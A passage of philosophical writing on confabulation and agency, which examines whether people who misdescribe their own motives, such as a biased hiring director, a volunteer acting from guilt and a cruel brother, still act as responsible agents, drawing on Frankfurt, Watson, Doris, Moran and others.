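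Sullivan-Bissett argued in 2015 that people's explanations of their biased choices can be innocent in this sense. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, discusses a company director who hires Tim rather than Arya. The conditions apply to her explanation as follows:

1. *The cause.* Implicit bias led the director to prefer Tim. The example simply assumes this, which researchers can rarely establish about a real decision.
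2. *The explanation.* She says that Tim presented himself more confidently and had more relevant experience. In fact, Arya matched him on both.
3. *The cost.* The director is wrong about why she chose Tim, and now also has two false beliefs about the candidates. A shopper who picks a nightgown for its position, and says that she chose it for being softer, pays only the first cost if it really is softer.
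4. *The benefit.* The director goes on seeing herself as a competent person who acts for reasons. Bortolotti cites psychological evidence that people who see themselves this way are better at acquiring and using information, and persist longer with their goals.
5. *The alternatives.* To do better, the director would have needed an explanation that mentioned her bias, and it would have had to support her sense of competence as well as the false one did.

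The fourth step is the least secure. A general sense of competence may well help people learn, but that doesn't show that this one explanation helped the director know more than she otherwise would have. Feeling competent could equally stop her from rereading the applications. Her explanation has a more direct benefit if her colleagues are paying attention. They can check her claim that Tim had more experience, and one of them may point out that Arya had just as much. They may also hold her to the same standard the next time they hire, which would be useful mindshaping. But if nobody challenges her, the political surveys suggest that arguing for her reasons may strengthen her belief in them.

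The fifth step depends on why the correct explanation was out of reach. Bortolotti takes three possibilities from Sullivan-Bissett. The director may have no way of finding out that bias affected her. She may have learned about bias at a training day but refuse to apply the lesson to herself because she thinks she is fair. Or she may consider the idea and dismiss it as implausible, as the shoppers did when the interviewers asked about position. In the first case, she has a good excuse. In the second, she rejected an available explanation, so it is hard to call her innocent.

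An obvious objection is that the director could have said "I don't know." Bortolotti answers that people in her position don't realize that they don't know their reasons. A plausible reason comes to mind, it feels like the real one, and nothing prompts them to doubt it. Admitting ignorance would also have done less to support the director's sense of herself as someone who makes decisions for reasons.

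The first part of this answer is good but limited. People can admit ignorance when something alerts them to it, as dumbfounded students do when they run out of arguments, and as P.S. did about words that only his right hemisphere had received. The shopper had no such warning. Hardly anyone would suspect that the order of goods on a table had influenced them, and being wrong did her little harm. A director who has attended the training day has been warned, and she could say, "I think it was his experience, but let me check," instead of giving a confident explanation or none at all. This would leave her sense of competence largely intact, and checking would have shown her that Arya had just as much experience.

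## A quarrel with a hidden motive, and identifying with a desire one does not have

The company director knew she had made a choice but was wrong about why. A person can also make a decision without noticing it. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a small difference. The friend's offhand remarks annoy him, his replies grow sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his grievances had hardened into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had made his replies sharper.

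The man's desires led to a decision, and the decision led him to say hurtful things, which is roughly how people usually come to act. He was not drunk or acting under a compulsion. Yet he may feel that it was his resentment speaking, and that he did not end the friendship himself.

### Who ended the friendship

Philosophers often say that a person acts when a belief and a desire of hers cause her behaviour in the right way. The quarrel seems to meet this condition, so if the man did not end the friendship, the condition must be incomplete. Velleman thinks it omits a further motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which is closely related to the wish for self-understanding in the rest of his theory. When someone acts in the full sense, this desire reinforces the motive that makes most sense to him. The man could not weigh up a decision he did not know he had made, so his resolve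 ended the friendship without this reinforcement, and on this view he did not end it himself.

In *Agency and Alienation*, the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby replies that the belief-and-desire story creates the puzzle. If we begin with states inside a man causing his body to move, we will wonder what part he plays, and adding another state will not help. Hornsby begins instead with a person doing something. An action just is someone's doing something, so we do not have to choose between the man and his resentment when we ask who spoke.

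This is convincing about the sharp words, which the man meant to say, but less helpful about the friendship. Someone who slams a door to make a point may also wake the baby without intending to. The man intentionally answered his friend, and his answer ended the friendship. Whether he also ended it intentionally depends on whether a resolve he had not noticed can be his intention, and Hornsby's starting point does not settle that.

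The friend may wonder whether to resent him. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson observed that when someone's behaviour makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes, we tend to stop resenting him and see him as a problem to understand or manage. That seems right about a patient in psychoanalysis whose behaviour baffles even him. But if the friend found out about the resolve, he would probably be more hurt than before, because he could no longer blame the quarrel on a bad afternoon.

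### Frankfurt's levels of desire

Frankfurt's test is whether the man wanted his resolve to move him. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, builds the test from four notions:

- A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something or to refrain from doing it. People can have such a desire without knowing it, or even while believing that they don't.
- A person's *will* is the first-order desire that moves her "all the way to action", or would move her if she acted.
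- A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A doctor who treats addicts may want to feel a craving for their drug so that he understands them better, without wanting to take any. He need not have the craving already.
- A *second-order volition*, the wish that a particular desire be one's will, does require having that desire already. Nobody can coherently want her wish to concentrate on her work to move her, he thinks, if she has no wish to concentrate on it.

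Frankfurt illustrates the theory with three addicts. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own moved him, although the craving is literally one of his desires. A wanton addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. A willing addict could not stop if he tried, but he is delighted with his craving. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

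In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asked why second-order desires should have this authority, since they are simply more desires, and someone might not care which of *them* wins. Frankfurt had already said that a "decisive" commitment to a desire leaves no further question to ask, but Watson found this arbitrary. According to Scanlon's *Reasons and Passions*, Frankfurt held in later articles that having the will one wants is a matter of identifying *wholeheartedly* with some of one's attitudes rather than others. Holton's *Identification* (2009) adds that identifying with a desire in this later sense means accepting it, which a person can do without endorsing it.

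Wholeheartedness may answer Watson, but it does not protect people from mistakes about their motives. The man in the quarrel may have felt wholehearted about making peace because he had not noticed the resolve that would have divided him. As quoted by Peeters in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt also came to describe identification with the contents of one's own mind as the "default" condition. If people's desires are their own until they reject them, the resolve was the man's and he was the one who ended the friendship. But by the same rule, every influence that people fail to notice would be theirs, including the sunshine that made the diner generous. If a desire is instead theirs only once they accept it, it is hard to see how they could accept one they know nothing about.

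### Compassion that is missing, idle or misdescribed

Marta volunteers to spend her Sunday afternoons with a lonely old man. She believes she does this out of compassion, and she is glad to have that motive. She could be wrong about her motive in several ways, and Frankfurt's theory has different implications for each.

**She has no compassion.** Suppose Marta feels little for the old man. Her parents taught her that keeping a Sunday free is selfish, and she visits him because she would feel guilty staying home. Whether she has the desire she endorses depends on how we describe that desire. Frankfurt usually identifies a desire by the action it is a desire to perform. On that description, Marta has the desire she endorses, because she wants to visit the old man, that desire moves her, and she wants it to. But this description leaves out why she wants to visit him. Watson notes that a single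 desire can have several sources. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she enjoys eating, or because she wants to stay healthy. Marta endorses a desire to visit *for the old man's sake*, and she has no such desire.

By Frankfurt's definition, she has no second-order volition in favour of compassion, though she would swear she does. At most she wants to be compassionate, much as the doctor wants a craving. If she has no attitude towards acting from guilt, then she acts wantonly every Sunday, because Frankfurt thinks adults act wantonly when they respond to desires about which they have no second-order volition. This is odd, because Frankfurt's wanton does not care what moves him, and Marta cares a great deal. She is mistaken about which desires she has, but on Frankfurt's theory her mistake counts as indifference. If she has a standing wish never to act out of guilt, she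 is closer to the unwilling addict, except that she doesn't struggle, because she doesn't know there is anything to struggle against.

In another version of the case, Marta does feel compassion for the old man, but not enough to get her out of the house, and she goes out of guilt. Frankfurt's theory handles this version well, because she has the desire she endorses. He describes a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, but who acts on some other desire. The man still wants to concentrate, but he does not have the will he wants, and neither does Marta. Frankfurt says that people feel the lack of free will when their will differs from the one they want. Marta does not feel this lack, because she believes the two match.

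Her case would be different if compassion and guilt both moved her and either alone would have been enough. The desire she endorses would then be effective, and she would resemble the willing addict. So whether she acts with the will she wants may depend on whether she would have gone without the guilt, which she can't find out by examining her feelings on the bus.

**She misdescribes what moves her.** In this version, Marta goes to the old man's door because of a warm feeling that she calls compassion but that is mostly pleasure at being needed. If she attends to the feeling and thinks, "I'm glad *this* moves me," she has endorsed a real desire under the wrong name, just as someone who points at a lawyer and says "That doctor is kind" has still praised the lawyer. If she instead thinks, "I want compassion to move me, and I suppose this must be it," she has endorsed compassion, and if she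 has none, she has again endorsed a desire she does not have.

Frankfurt raises a related difficulty in a footnote. A man admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, though he has no idea what that is. He seems to have a second-order volition without having the desire it concerns. Frankfurt thinks the case is odd because of how the man identifies the desire, and leaves open whether it is an exception. Marta's thoughts about her motives are probably too vague to settle whether she endorses the feeling itself or the compassion she takes it to be.

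The man in the quarrel is most like Marta when her compassion is idle. His wish to make peace was real, since it brought him to the meeting, but once they began talking, his resolve to end the friendship directed what he did. If he wanted the wish for peace to guide him, then on Frankfurt's theory he ended the friendship against his own will without knowing it.

### Requiring accurate self-knowledge

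The simplest repair is to say that endorsement makes a motive someone's own only if she knows which motive is moving her. Marta's endorsement would then fail in the first two versions, and in the third it would count only after she described the feeling correctly.

This reinstates the accuracy requirement, so Doris's sceptical argument applies to it too. It also contradicts Frankfurt, who allows that people deceive themselves about second-order desires as well as first-order ones. And it excludes too much. Frankfurt observes that some people are "naturally moved by kindness when they want to be kind", without forethought or effort. A modest volunteer might want to be kind and be moved by kindness, yet think she visits out of habit. Her will is the one she wants, so it would be perverse to deny that the kindness is hers just because she gives herself too little credit.

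Her error does matter for *exercising* freedom of the will. Frankfurt thinks a person does this by bringing her will into line with her second-order volitions, which he distinguishes from a match that is "only a happy chance". Someone who is usually wrong about her motives will find it hard to bring her will into line, because she will correct the wrong desires.

### Endorsement as a policy

Marta's endorsement could also be a policy. When she says she wants compassion to move her, she may mean that she intends to act from compassion from now on and to give it weight when she plans her Sundays. Policies about one's own desires are central to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of agency. Such a policy can be about a desire one does not have, just as someone with no patience can sensibly resolve to become more patient.

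This explains how Marta can endorse compassion she does not have, and the policy may do her some good, since self-ascriptions can become true when people live up to them. But the policy concerns future visits, and the question was whether last Sunday's visit expressed her agency. A policy also needs monitoring. A person who has resolved to stop drinking knows when she has had a drink, but Marta believes she is already following her policy, so nothing prompts her to change.

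### Whether she would still approve

The philosopher Paul Katsafanas finds a less demanding condition in Nietzsche. As Alfano reports it in *The Nietzschean precedent for anti-reflective, dialogical agency*, a person exercises agency in acting if learning about the drives and emotions her action expresses would not lead her to disapprove of the action. She need not know what those drives and emotions are, or that she would approve. The same kind of test seemed right for the political opinions that researchers had planted.

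If Marta learned that she had visited the old man out of guilt, she might be disappointed in herself. She would probably not disapprove of the visit, because he still had company. She would therefore meet Alfano's condition as worded, since it concerns her approval of the *action*. Frankfurt was asking whether she wants this *motive* to move her, and she may not. The two questions have different answers whenever someone does a good thing for a reason she dislikes. A stricter version of the condition could require her to approve of the motive too, but it would disqualify many decent acts.

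Katsafanas's condition is also weaker than Doris's test for a defeater because, as Alfano explains, Nietzsche is concerned with causes that a person would reject outright. A voter who learned that ballot order had tipped her choice might say that her candidate was perfectly good. She does not disapprove of her vote, so she meets Katsafanas's condition, although the ballot order is still a defeater.

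A more practical difficulty is that learning about a motive can change what someone approves of. Many of the Swedes who accepted a false record of their political opinions went on to defend it. The man in the quarrel has a stronger incentive to approve of what he learns, because he has less to regret if he decides that the friendship was over anyway. His approval afterwards is therefore poor evidence of whether he approved at the time. A better test is how he would have reacted if he had discovered the resolve the day before the meeting. He might well have been appalled and telephoned his friend to make peace.

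Even that reaction might not show that the resolve was alien to him. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) criticises Frankfurt's account for confusing the desires that are a person's own with those that *should* be her own if she is to be free. An alcoholic can sincerely want her desire to drink to have no effect on what she does, even though that desire is central to who she is. Similarly, if the man were appalled at his resentment, that would show that he wanted to be a different sort of friend, but he could still be a resentful one.

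### Values instead of endorsement

Watson himself explains free action without appealing to second-order desires. He distinguishes *valuing* something, which involves thinking it good, from merely wanting it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet but see nothing good in doing so. Watson calls the considerations behind a person's judgments about what to do her valuational system, and the considerations that move her to act her motivational system. She acts freely to the extent that her valuational system governs her motivational system.

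Watson's view helps Marta. He thinks people mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, and only rarely which of their desires should move them. She can therefore judge that visiting a lonely man is worthwhile without identifying any desire in herself. Her judgment is about the visit, so it has an object even if she has no compassion.

Her mistake still causes trouble at the next step, Watson's claim that the two systems harmonise to the extent that what determines a person's judgments also determines her actions. Marta judges the visit worthwhile because the old man is lonely, but she goes because of guilt from her upbringing. Watson treats such feelings as independent of a person's values, as with the compunction that keeps someone near her family when she sees no reason to stay. In his examples, these feelings obstruct what a person thinks best, whereas Marta's guilt leads her to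 do what she thinks she should, even though her values are not what moves her.

Watson also requires some self-knowledge, because he identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would articulate "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". Doris drops this condition. As Alfano summarises his view, behaviour is an exercise of agency if it expresses strong, long-standing values that the person accepts as justifying what she does, even if she does not know she has them. *Desires and Beliefs* supports part of this view by arguing that a person may properly be identified with beliefs she does not realise she has.

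Doris's version draws finer distinctions about the quarrel than the others do. Suppose the man thinks of himself as easygoing but has cared for years about being treated with respect, and has drifted away from other friends who belittled him. His resolve then expressed something he accepts as a reason, so he acted as an agent in ending the friendship, even if he didn't recognize his motive at the time. Or suppose the resolve grew out of envy at his friend's promotion, which he would never offer as a reason for dropping anyone. Then envy moved him the way sunshine moved the diner. To tell these cases apart, we would have to know how he has treated his other friends, because his words to this one could have been just as sharp in either case.

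## What the human cases have in common, and how reflectivists reply

Philosophers can stipulate what moved Marta or the man in the quarrel, but researchers have to find out what moved a real person, and some experiments do this much better than others.

| Case | What the person gets wrong | How researchers know | How well the result has held up | Did she also have a good reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
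| Ballot order | Presumably why she preferred this candidate, though nobody asked | A lottery sets the order | Well for obscure offices, poorly for prominent ones | Yes for supporting the candidate, but not for preferring her to similar rivals |
| Split-brain patient | Why his left hand chose a shovel | They showed the cause to one hemisphere | Seen in a few patients; what the surgery divides is in dispute | Yes, a shovel goes with snow |
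| Identical stockings | Whether position affected her choice | Choices varied with position across the group | Mixed; the favoured position varies | No, the pairs were the same |
| Swapped photographs | Which face she chose, and sometimes why | They made the swap | People often fail to object, but may notice more than they say | Probably, for her original choice |
| Julie and Mark | Perhaps nothing; she can't justify her judgment | They rebut her reasons and see what is left | Real, but rarer than first reported | Often, such as the risk of harm |
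| Police chief | Why she values a qualification | They compare ratings of a man and a woman | Did not replicate in a much larger study | Often, since the qualification is relevant |
| Reversed survey | What she answered earlier | They altered the record | People often accept false answers; effects on voting are mixed | Yes, but for the opposite view |

### What the cases establish

The cases of the split-brain patient and the swapped photographs show that someone can sincerely give a false explanation of her own choice. In both cases the experimenters knew that a particular statement was false. The Brains Blog's *Confabulatory explanations* points out that patients and healthy people lack the truth for different reasons. Brain damage or surgery may make the information inaccessible to a patient, whereas a healthy person is subject to the ordinary limits of introspection, memory and self-interpretation.

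False explanations sound like true ones, as Johansson (2006) found in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*. This is the best evidence for the stronger claim that they also *feel* like true ones to the people giving them. That claim is an inference, though a fair one, since people who doubt what they are saying tend to hedge.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further, arguing that if people can't tell confabulation from introspection, both probably come from the same process, in which people interpret themselves much as they interpret others. Andreotta (2020), in *Confabulation and Introspection*, defends the contrary view that people can know their own beliefs and intentions by introspection, even if they sometimes make mistakes. Carruthers's inference is too quick, because things that seem the same to someone can come from different processes. For example,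 a person may be unable to tell a childhood scene she remembers from one she has pieced together from photographs.

None of the cases shows that false self-explanation is common. Researchers designed most of them to produce mistakes. In studies of ordinary trade-offs, such as rent against travel time, people often explained themselves accurately.

There is little evidence that false self-explanations affect choices that matter. Ballot order changes real votes, but nobody recorded the voters' explanations. The people who defended the wrong photograph had nothing at stake. The Swedish election survey comes closest, but the similar study in Argentina found no effect on how people intended to vote.

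In most of the cases, the person had a good reason for some part of what she did, even if it was not the reason she gave. Several replies to Doris depend on this.

### Accurate reflection as an ideal

Vargas thinks reflectivists should claim only that accurate reflection belongs to an ideal form of agency, a view he calls normative reflectivism. Many readers of Kant leave it open whether anyone has ever acted as the moral law demands, and philosophers who write about virtue often say that truly wise people are rare. Neither group gives up its ideal for that reason. Vargas also compares agency to love. Perhaps an ideal lover would accept everything about her partner, but people love each other even though hardly anyone manages this.

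Doris has three objections to treating accuracy as an ideal. He doubts that anyone can show that one form of agency is better than another. He also imagines Duke, who understands reasons perfectly but keeps to himself, and says Duke has a less rich form of agency than people who talk things over. Finally, he argues that if an ideal's appeal is open to dispute, philosophers can't use it to choose between theories.

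Vargas replies that accuracy seems worth having where people can get it, even if other kinds of agency are good enough. Duke may be poor company, but if he grasps every consideration that matters to how he treats people, he is as fit for praise and blame as anyone. If he misses some because he never talks to anyone, his real problem is missing those considerations, and conversation is just a way of finding them. The appeal of reflectivism is disputed, but Vargas is describing its appeal to philosophers, which it can have without appealing to everyone.

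People who fall short of the ideal may still be responsible, so a normative reflectivist also needs a lower standard. Vargas suggests a modest degree of responsiveness to reasons. A person might meet this standard if, given all the facts about her action, she would see herself as having responded to a sufficient reason for it. An arbitrary cause would then not be enough to cast doubt on her agency. A sceptic would have to show that she would accept *none* of the action's causes as a sufficient reason. A voter may pass this test even if ballot order tipped her towards a candidate, provided the candidate's experience also moved her. How often defeaters operate also becomes important, a question Doris mostly tries to avoid.

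Doris warns that any decision may contain any number of arbitrary influences. Vargas parodies this by arguing that some influences on our decisions are rational, so there may be other rational influences, and for all anyone knows, any decision may contain any number of them. The parody illustrates how little follows from ignorance alone. Doris can answer that ignorance is enough for his purposes, because he puts the burden of proof on whoever assigns blame.

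The experiments don't undermine Vargas's ideal, since none of them bears on whether accuracy is worth having. But the ideal supports reflectivism less than a reflectivist might hope, because responsiveness to reasons now determines who is responsible, and people can respond to reasons without reflecting.

### Errors that people can correct

William Hirstein, who proposed the two-stage account of clinical confabulation, and the philosopher Katrina Sifferd compare Doris's cases to perceptual illusions. Two lines of equal length can look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. The illusion doesn't show that people usually misjudge lengths, and anyone who needs the right answer can use a ruler. On this view, healthy people can also correct their mistakes about themselves when enough depends on it.

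The comparison is a good reply to those who infer from a few striking experiments that people are usually wrong about themselves. It gives less reason to expect that people can correct the mistakes they do make. In the supermarket study, customers who expected to take their chosen jam or tea home were no better than other customers at noticing a swap. A shopper also has no independent way to check her motives, because she sees the goods in only one order and cannot compare what she would have chosen in another.

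Warnings may not help much either. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, describes an experiment by Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross in which pairs of people took a supposed test of social intelligence. The researchers told one member of each pair that he had scored above average and the other that she had scored below. Those told they had scored well were more likely to think the test was good. The researchers then explained that people tend to judge tests in ways that protect their self-esteem. Participants accepted that this bias existed but saw it more readily in the other person's opinion than in their own. Someone who has measured the two lines in a visual illusion, by contrast, knows that her own eyes misled her.

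Precautions such as fixing hiring criteria in advance can still work, because they do not depend on insight into oneself. Reflectivists can welcome this kind of reflection, in which people think about their likely weaknesses and act on their conclusions. But it relies on knowledge of people in general, so it can protect a choice without meeting the accuracy requirement.

### Responding to reasons without knowing it

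The philosopher Neil Levy replies instead that processes outside a person's awareness may still respond to reasons she ought to accept. Suppose a teacher moves a boy to the front row because she has unconsciously noticed his squint, but says she moved him because he chatters. Her explanation is false, yet she responded to a good reason for moving him. Similarly, the split-brain patient chose the shovel in response to a picture he couldn't describe.

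Vargas cites Nomy Arpaly's related view that people can deserve moral credit for acting on considerations they don't think of as moral. He adds that reasons can influence people through what they notice and the habits they have formed, as well as through conscious decisions.

Levy's standard depends on what a person *ought* to accept as a reason, while Doris's depends on what she would accept. Imagine a woman brought up to think that complaining is weak. She leaves a firm because her manager's bullying frightens her, but she never admits this to herself and tells everyone that she was tired of the commute. If someone pointed out her fear, she would refuse to treat it as a reason for leaving. Her fear is a defeater by Doris's definition, but Levy's standard seems to give the better verdict, that she left for a good reason.

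His standard can't be a requirement for agency, though. The landlord who turns people away for their skin colour, and says so, isn't responding to anything he ought to accept as a reason, but he is plainly responsible for turning them away. At most, tracking good reasons is one way to act as an agent.

The reply also works only where the person's choice could be tracking a real reason. Being first on a ballot doesn't make someone a better treasurer, and being at the right-hand end of a table doesn't make stockings last longer. Where the reply does work, it defends agency without appealing to reflection. Levy may not be content with that, because he also thinks awareness of our reasons is important for moral responsibility, as Sandis (2015) notes in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*.

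### The shopper's reason and the reason why she chose

Sandis thinks psychologists have confused two kinds of explanation. He calls a consideration that someone acts on an *agential reason*. A shopper's agential reason might be the supposed fact that one pair of stockings is smoother, even if it isn't. Her mood, her upbringing or the layout of the table may explain why she believed this or gave it weight, but they are not considerations she acted on. In Sandis's example, BSE was the reason a cow died, but it was not the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, the position of the stockings can be the reason why the shopper chose them without being *her* reason.

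In Sandis's example, Professor Moody marks essays more harshly when he is in a bad mood, though he believes he marks on merit alone. He takes marks off for a reference to Julio Iglesias because it strikes him as pedestrian. On a better day he might have found it imaginative. According to Sandis, the mood explains why Moody found the reference pedestrian, but his reason for the low mark was still that it was pedestrian.

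Sandis supports his view with a study from Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, a 1957 book about advertising. Researchers gave women the same detergent in three boxes of different colours to try for a few weeks. The women said that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and often complained that the detergent in the blue box left clothes looking dirty. They praised the detergent in the third box. If a woman then bought the third because she thought it washed better, Sandis would say she was right about her reason and wrong about the detergent. The box would have affected her choice by changing her belief. Her stated reason would have played no part only if the box had led her to buy the detergent whatever she believed about it.

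This is convincing for the detergent case, since the women had weeks to form an opinion before anyone asked for it. Sandis says the evidence confirms that position works in the same way, but the stocking study can't show whether shoppers had any view of the weave before the interviewer asked. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also denied that position had affected them. Sandis wonders exactly how the interviewers asked about this, but the denial was a claim about causes, and probably false.

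He accepts that his account doesn't cover every case. He thinks dumbfounded people hold their moral beliefs for no reason at all, although the students who doubted that the siblings would come to no harm do seem to have had a reason. People who defend a swapped photograph may also have had no agential reason, and may invent one because they assume they must have had one.

Sandis's distinction is useful mainly because it leads us to ask what a person has to be right *about*. In another of his examples, Frank hires Arno instead of Maureen because he thinks Arno types faster. Maureen is at least as fast, but Frank thinks otherwise because of a bias against women that he hasn't noticed. If the accuracy requirement concerns only the consideration Frank acted on, he meets it. If he must also know why he believed Arno was faster, he fails. But that would be an unreasonable requirement, because hardly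 anyone could trace all the influences on their beliefs.

The narrower requirement is easier to defend, but it doesn't answer Doris's main worry. Frank's hiring decision still depended on a bias he would be ashamed to cite, and knowing that he acted on a belief about typing doesn't make that bias harmless. What he acted on may affect what he is guilty of, though. Sandis points out that whether an act counts as a hate crime could depend on whether the person acted on considerations of race or only under the influence of a bias.

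### Making up one's mind

Like Moran, Sandis thinks that people know their reasons by making up their minds, without having to inspect them. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) distinguishes theoretical questions about oneself, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", which one answers by discovering something already true, from deliberative questions, such as "What am I going to do now?", which one answers by deciding.

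In most of the experiments, people answer theoretical questions about the past. They might do badly on these but well on deliberative questions, just as someone who can't remember what she ate last Tuesday can still order dinner. In Moran's terms, justifying reasons take priority over explanatory ones when a person is deciding what to do.

The reversed survey mixed the two kinds of question. A respondent who defends a reversed answer is wrong about what she marked, but if she has just made up her mind in its favour, "I agree with this" is true as an avowal. The people in the later political surveys who moved back toward their earlier views within a week had perhaps never really made up their minds, or had done so only briefly.

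Making up one's mind matters little if one doesn't act on it. *Does confabulation pose a threat to first-person authority* takes a view close to McGeer's, that people's authority over their own minds depends on living up to what they say about themselves. On this view, an occasional confabulation need not threaten a person's authority, even if she can't tell she is confabulating, but a systematic failure to act as she says does threaten it.

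Moran thinks that a person who makes a decision still needs to observe himself. He borrows from Sartre the example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler is fooling himself if he ignores how often he has broken such resolutions. He also has to stand by his decision, because he is no longer deciding anything if he treats the resolution merely as evidence about what he will probably do.

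Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, argues that Moran's account of self-knowledge seems to face a circle or a regress when it deals with beliefs that people form by deliberating, and that it also has trouble with beliefs they form in other ways. A shopper's impression that one pair feels finer presumably does not come from deliberation. Philosophers still disagree about how someone can learn what she believes by looking at the world. According to the Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), at least seven of them, including Moran, have offered distinctive accounts. They are developing an idea from Gareth Evans, who did little to explain why this procedure should produce knowledge.

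Even if Moran is right, a defeater can still influence the deliberation itself. A voter swayed by ballot order can avow her decision with full authority, and she might have avowed a different decision with equal authority if the lottery had listed another candidate first. Moran's account therefore withstands the evidence that people explain past choices badly, but we can't use it to tell when arbitrary causes have shaped a decision.

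### An obligation to know one's reasons

Keeling uses the evidence of confabulation to argue for a view like Moran's. She proposes that people are rationally obliged to explain their attitudes by knowledgeably citing the reasons for which they hold them. Someone who says she prefers an expensive yogurt should be able to mention its flavour. If she says, "The advert made it look like something sophisticated people eat," we will think there is something wrong with her preference, even if her explanation is true. According to Keeling, people confabulate because they want to have met this obligation but have no suitable reason to give. This desire biases how they treat the evidence, so a plausible reason comes to mind easily and they overlook signs that it played no part.

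She offers three observations in support:

1. People who confabulate mostly cite reasons rather than mere causes. Participants defending a reversed moral principle said that innocent people should never get hurt, not that their parents had drummed this into them.
2. They do it even without an audience. In studies by Timothy Wilson and others in 1989, people wrote down reasons for their attitudes, and still confabulated, after researchers had told them that nobody would read the answers.
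3. They seem to invent reasons more readily for themselves than for others. When people described a quarrel with someone close to them, they cited more reasons for their own behaviour than observers did, while the observers cited more causes, such as character traits.

The third observation has the least support. Keeling acknowledges that nobody has tested it directly, and the study of quarrels did not check whether the reasons were false. The second observation rules out the idea that people confabulate only to impress whoever is asking, but it fits Mercier and Sperber's theory about as well as Keeling's. If reasoning is for justifying oneself to others, people may well prepare a justification before anyone asks for one.

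Keeling then argues that if people generally believe they have this obligation, they probably do have it, since otherwise we would need to explain why so many are mistaken. This shared belief is fairly weak evidence. People could have learned to expect reasons from one another because reasons help settle disagreements, whether or not rationality requires anyone to know their own.

It is also unclear what the shoppers should have done. If they had no reason for preferring one pair, they could not have known their reason. Keeling allows exceptions, such as cravings, for which no one expects a reason, but she thinks a preference for one pair of stockings does not qualify. Perhaps the obligation required the shoppers not to form a preference between identical things, or to give it up once they could find no reason for it. A shopper who said "I just picked one" would then have come closer to meeting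 the obligation than one who praised the knit.

Keeling accepts that people may know themselves no more reliably than they know others. This is compatible with her view because people can have an obligation that they often fail to meet. But only an agent can fail to meet an obligation. If the shopper ought to have known her reason and didn't, she was already someone from whom we can demand reasons, so knowing her reason can't be what made her an agent.

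### Which reflectivism survives

If the people in these cases were still agents, the evidence refutes the version of reflectivism on which a person exercises agency only when she is right about what moved her. The split-brain patient chose sensibly but explained his choice wrongly, and many of the people who liked one face and then praised another probably did the same. A philosopher could keep the accuracy requirement by denying that any of them acted as agents. No experiment can prove her wrong, but she would have no good answer to Doris's sceptical argument and would have to doubt much ordinary praise and blame.

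The experiments are compatible with a reflectivism that treats accurate self-knowledge as something agents should aim for. On this view, people take part in forming their attitudes by making up their minds, they ought to be able to say what their reasons are, and they act better when they can say so accurately. Its defenders still need a separate account of when someone is to blame, because nearly everyone sometimes falls short of this ideal. Frank and the teacher both misdescribed why they acted, but his mistake hid an injustice and hers an act of kindness.

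## Responsibility of people who misdescribe their own motives

Doris drops the accuracy requirement, so he needs another way to decide when people are responsible for what they do. One of his examples is a person who speaks out of cruelty while believing he speaks out of honesty. To fill in the details, suppose Leo tells his sister Anna at dinner, in front of her friends, that no publisher will ever want her novel, and he can see that it hurts her. He sincerely thinks he said it because she deserved the truth, but he said it for the pleasure of deflating her.

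If responsible agency required Leo to be right about his motive, he would have a strange excuse, namely that he thought too well of himself.

### Agency as the expression of values

Doris's alternative has four parts:

1. *Agency expresses values.* A person exercises morally responsible agency when his behaviour expresses his values, whether or not he has reflected on them.
2. *Values are desires with a particular role.* A desire is one of Leo's values if he accepts it as decisive in his planning and would be willing to defend his plans by citing it. Vargas traces this idea to Bratman's work on planning. Leo can have a value without knowing it.
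3. *Patterns over time are the evidence.* One remark about one novel reveals little. If Leo has spent years belittling Anna's degree, her husband and her cooking, and usually waits for an audience, we can be more confident about what he values.
4. *People form their values and act on them by talking.* Asked why he said it, Leo answers, "I was only being honest." This is a rationalization, and a false one, but it has consequences. The others must be willing to accept it, they will expect him to behave accordingly, and they will rely on it when they deal with him later. If he then flatters his boss about an equally bad novel, Anna can ask what happened to his honesty. Over many such exchanges, Doris thinks, people come to live in ways that express their values.

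The last part relies on something like mindshaping, in which people live up to what they or others say about them.

Doris also claims that ignorance about oneself can help people act on their values. Anna, for example, may greatly overrate her chances of publication. If she knew the odds, she might stop writing, so her mistake helps her act on something she cares about. His claim is plausible for mistakes about talents and prospects, where confidence keeps people going, but less so for mistakes about motives. Leo's belief in his own honesty might eventually make him more honest, if people hold him to it. But it might also let him go on hurting his sister without noticing that he should stop.

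### Whether cruelty is one of Leo's values

What the theory implies about Leo depends on how he would react to the truth. If someone convinced him that he enjoyed hurting Anna, he might shrug and say that she has always thought too much of herself and needed taking down a peg. In that case he accepts the desire to hurt her as a justification, and if he also plans around it, his remark expressed one of his values even though he misdescribed his motive.

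But he might be appalled. In that case, the pleasure was a defeater, a cause he did not know about and would not accept as a reason. The theory seems to excuse him, just as it would excuse a voter whose choice depended on ballot order. This is hard to accept, because few cruel people would defend their cruelty if they had to call it that, and Leo hurt Anna just as much even if he is appalled.

Doris could reply that we have described the desire too narrowly. Leo may be unwilling to defend hurting people but willing to defend "not letting people get above themselves", and that may be what he was doing. Doris also allows several ways to be a responsible agent, so he can say that Leo is responsible on some other ground. The second reply covers more cases, including the one where Leo would reject every description of what moved him. But then something other than Leo's values has to explain why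 we blame him.

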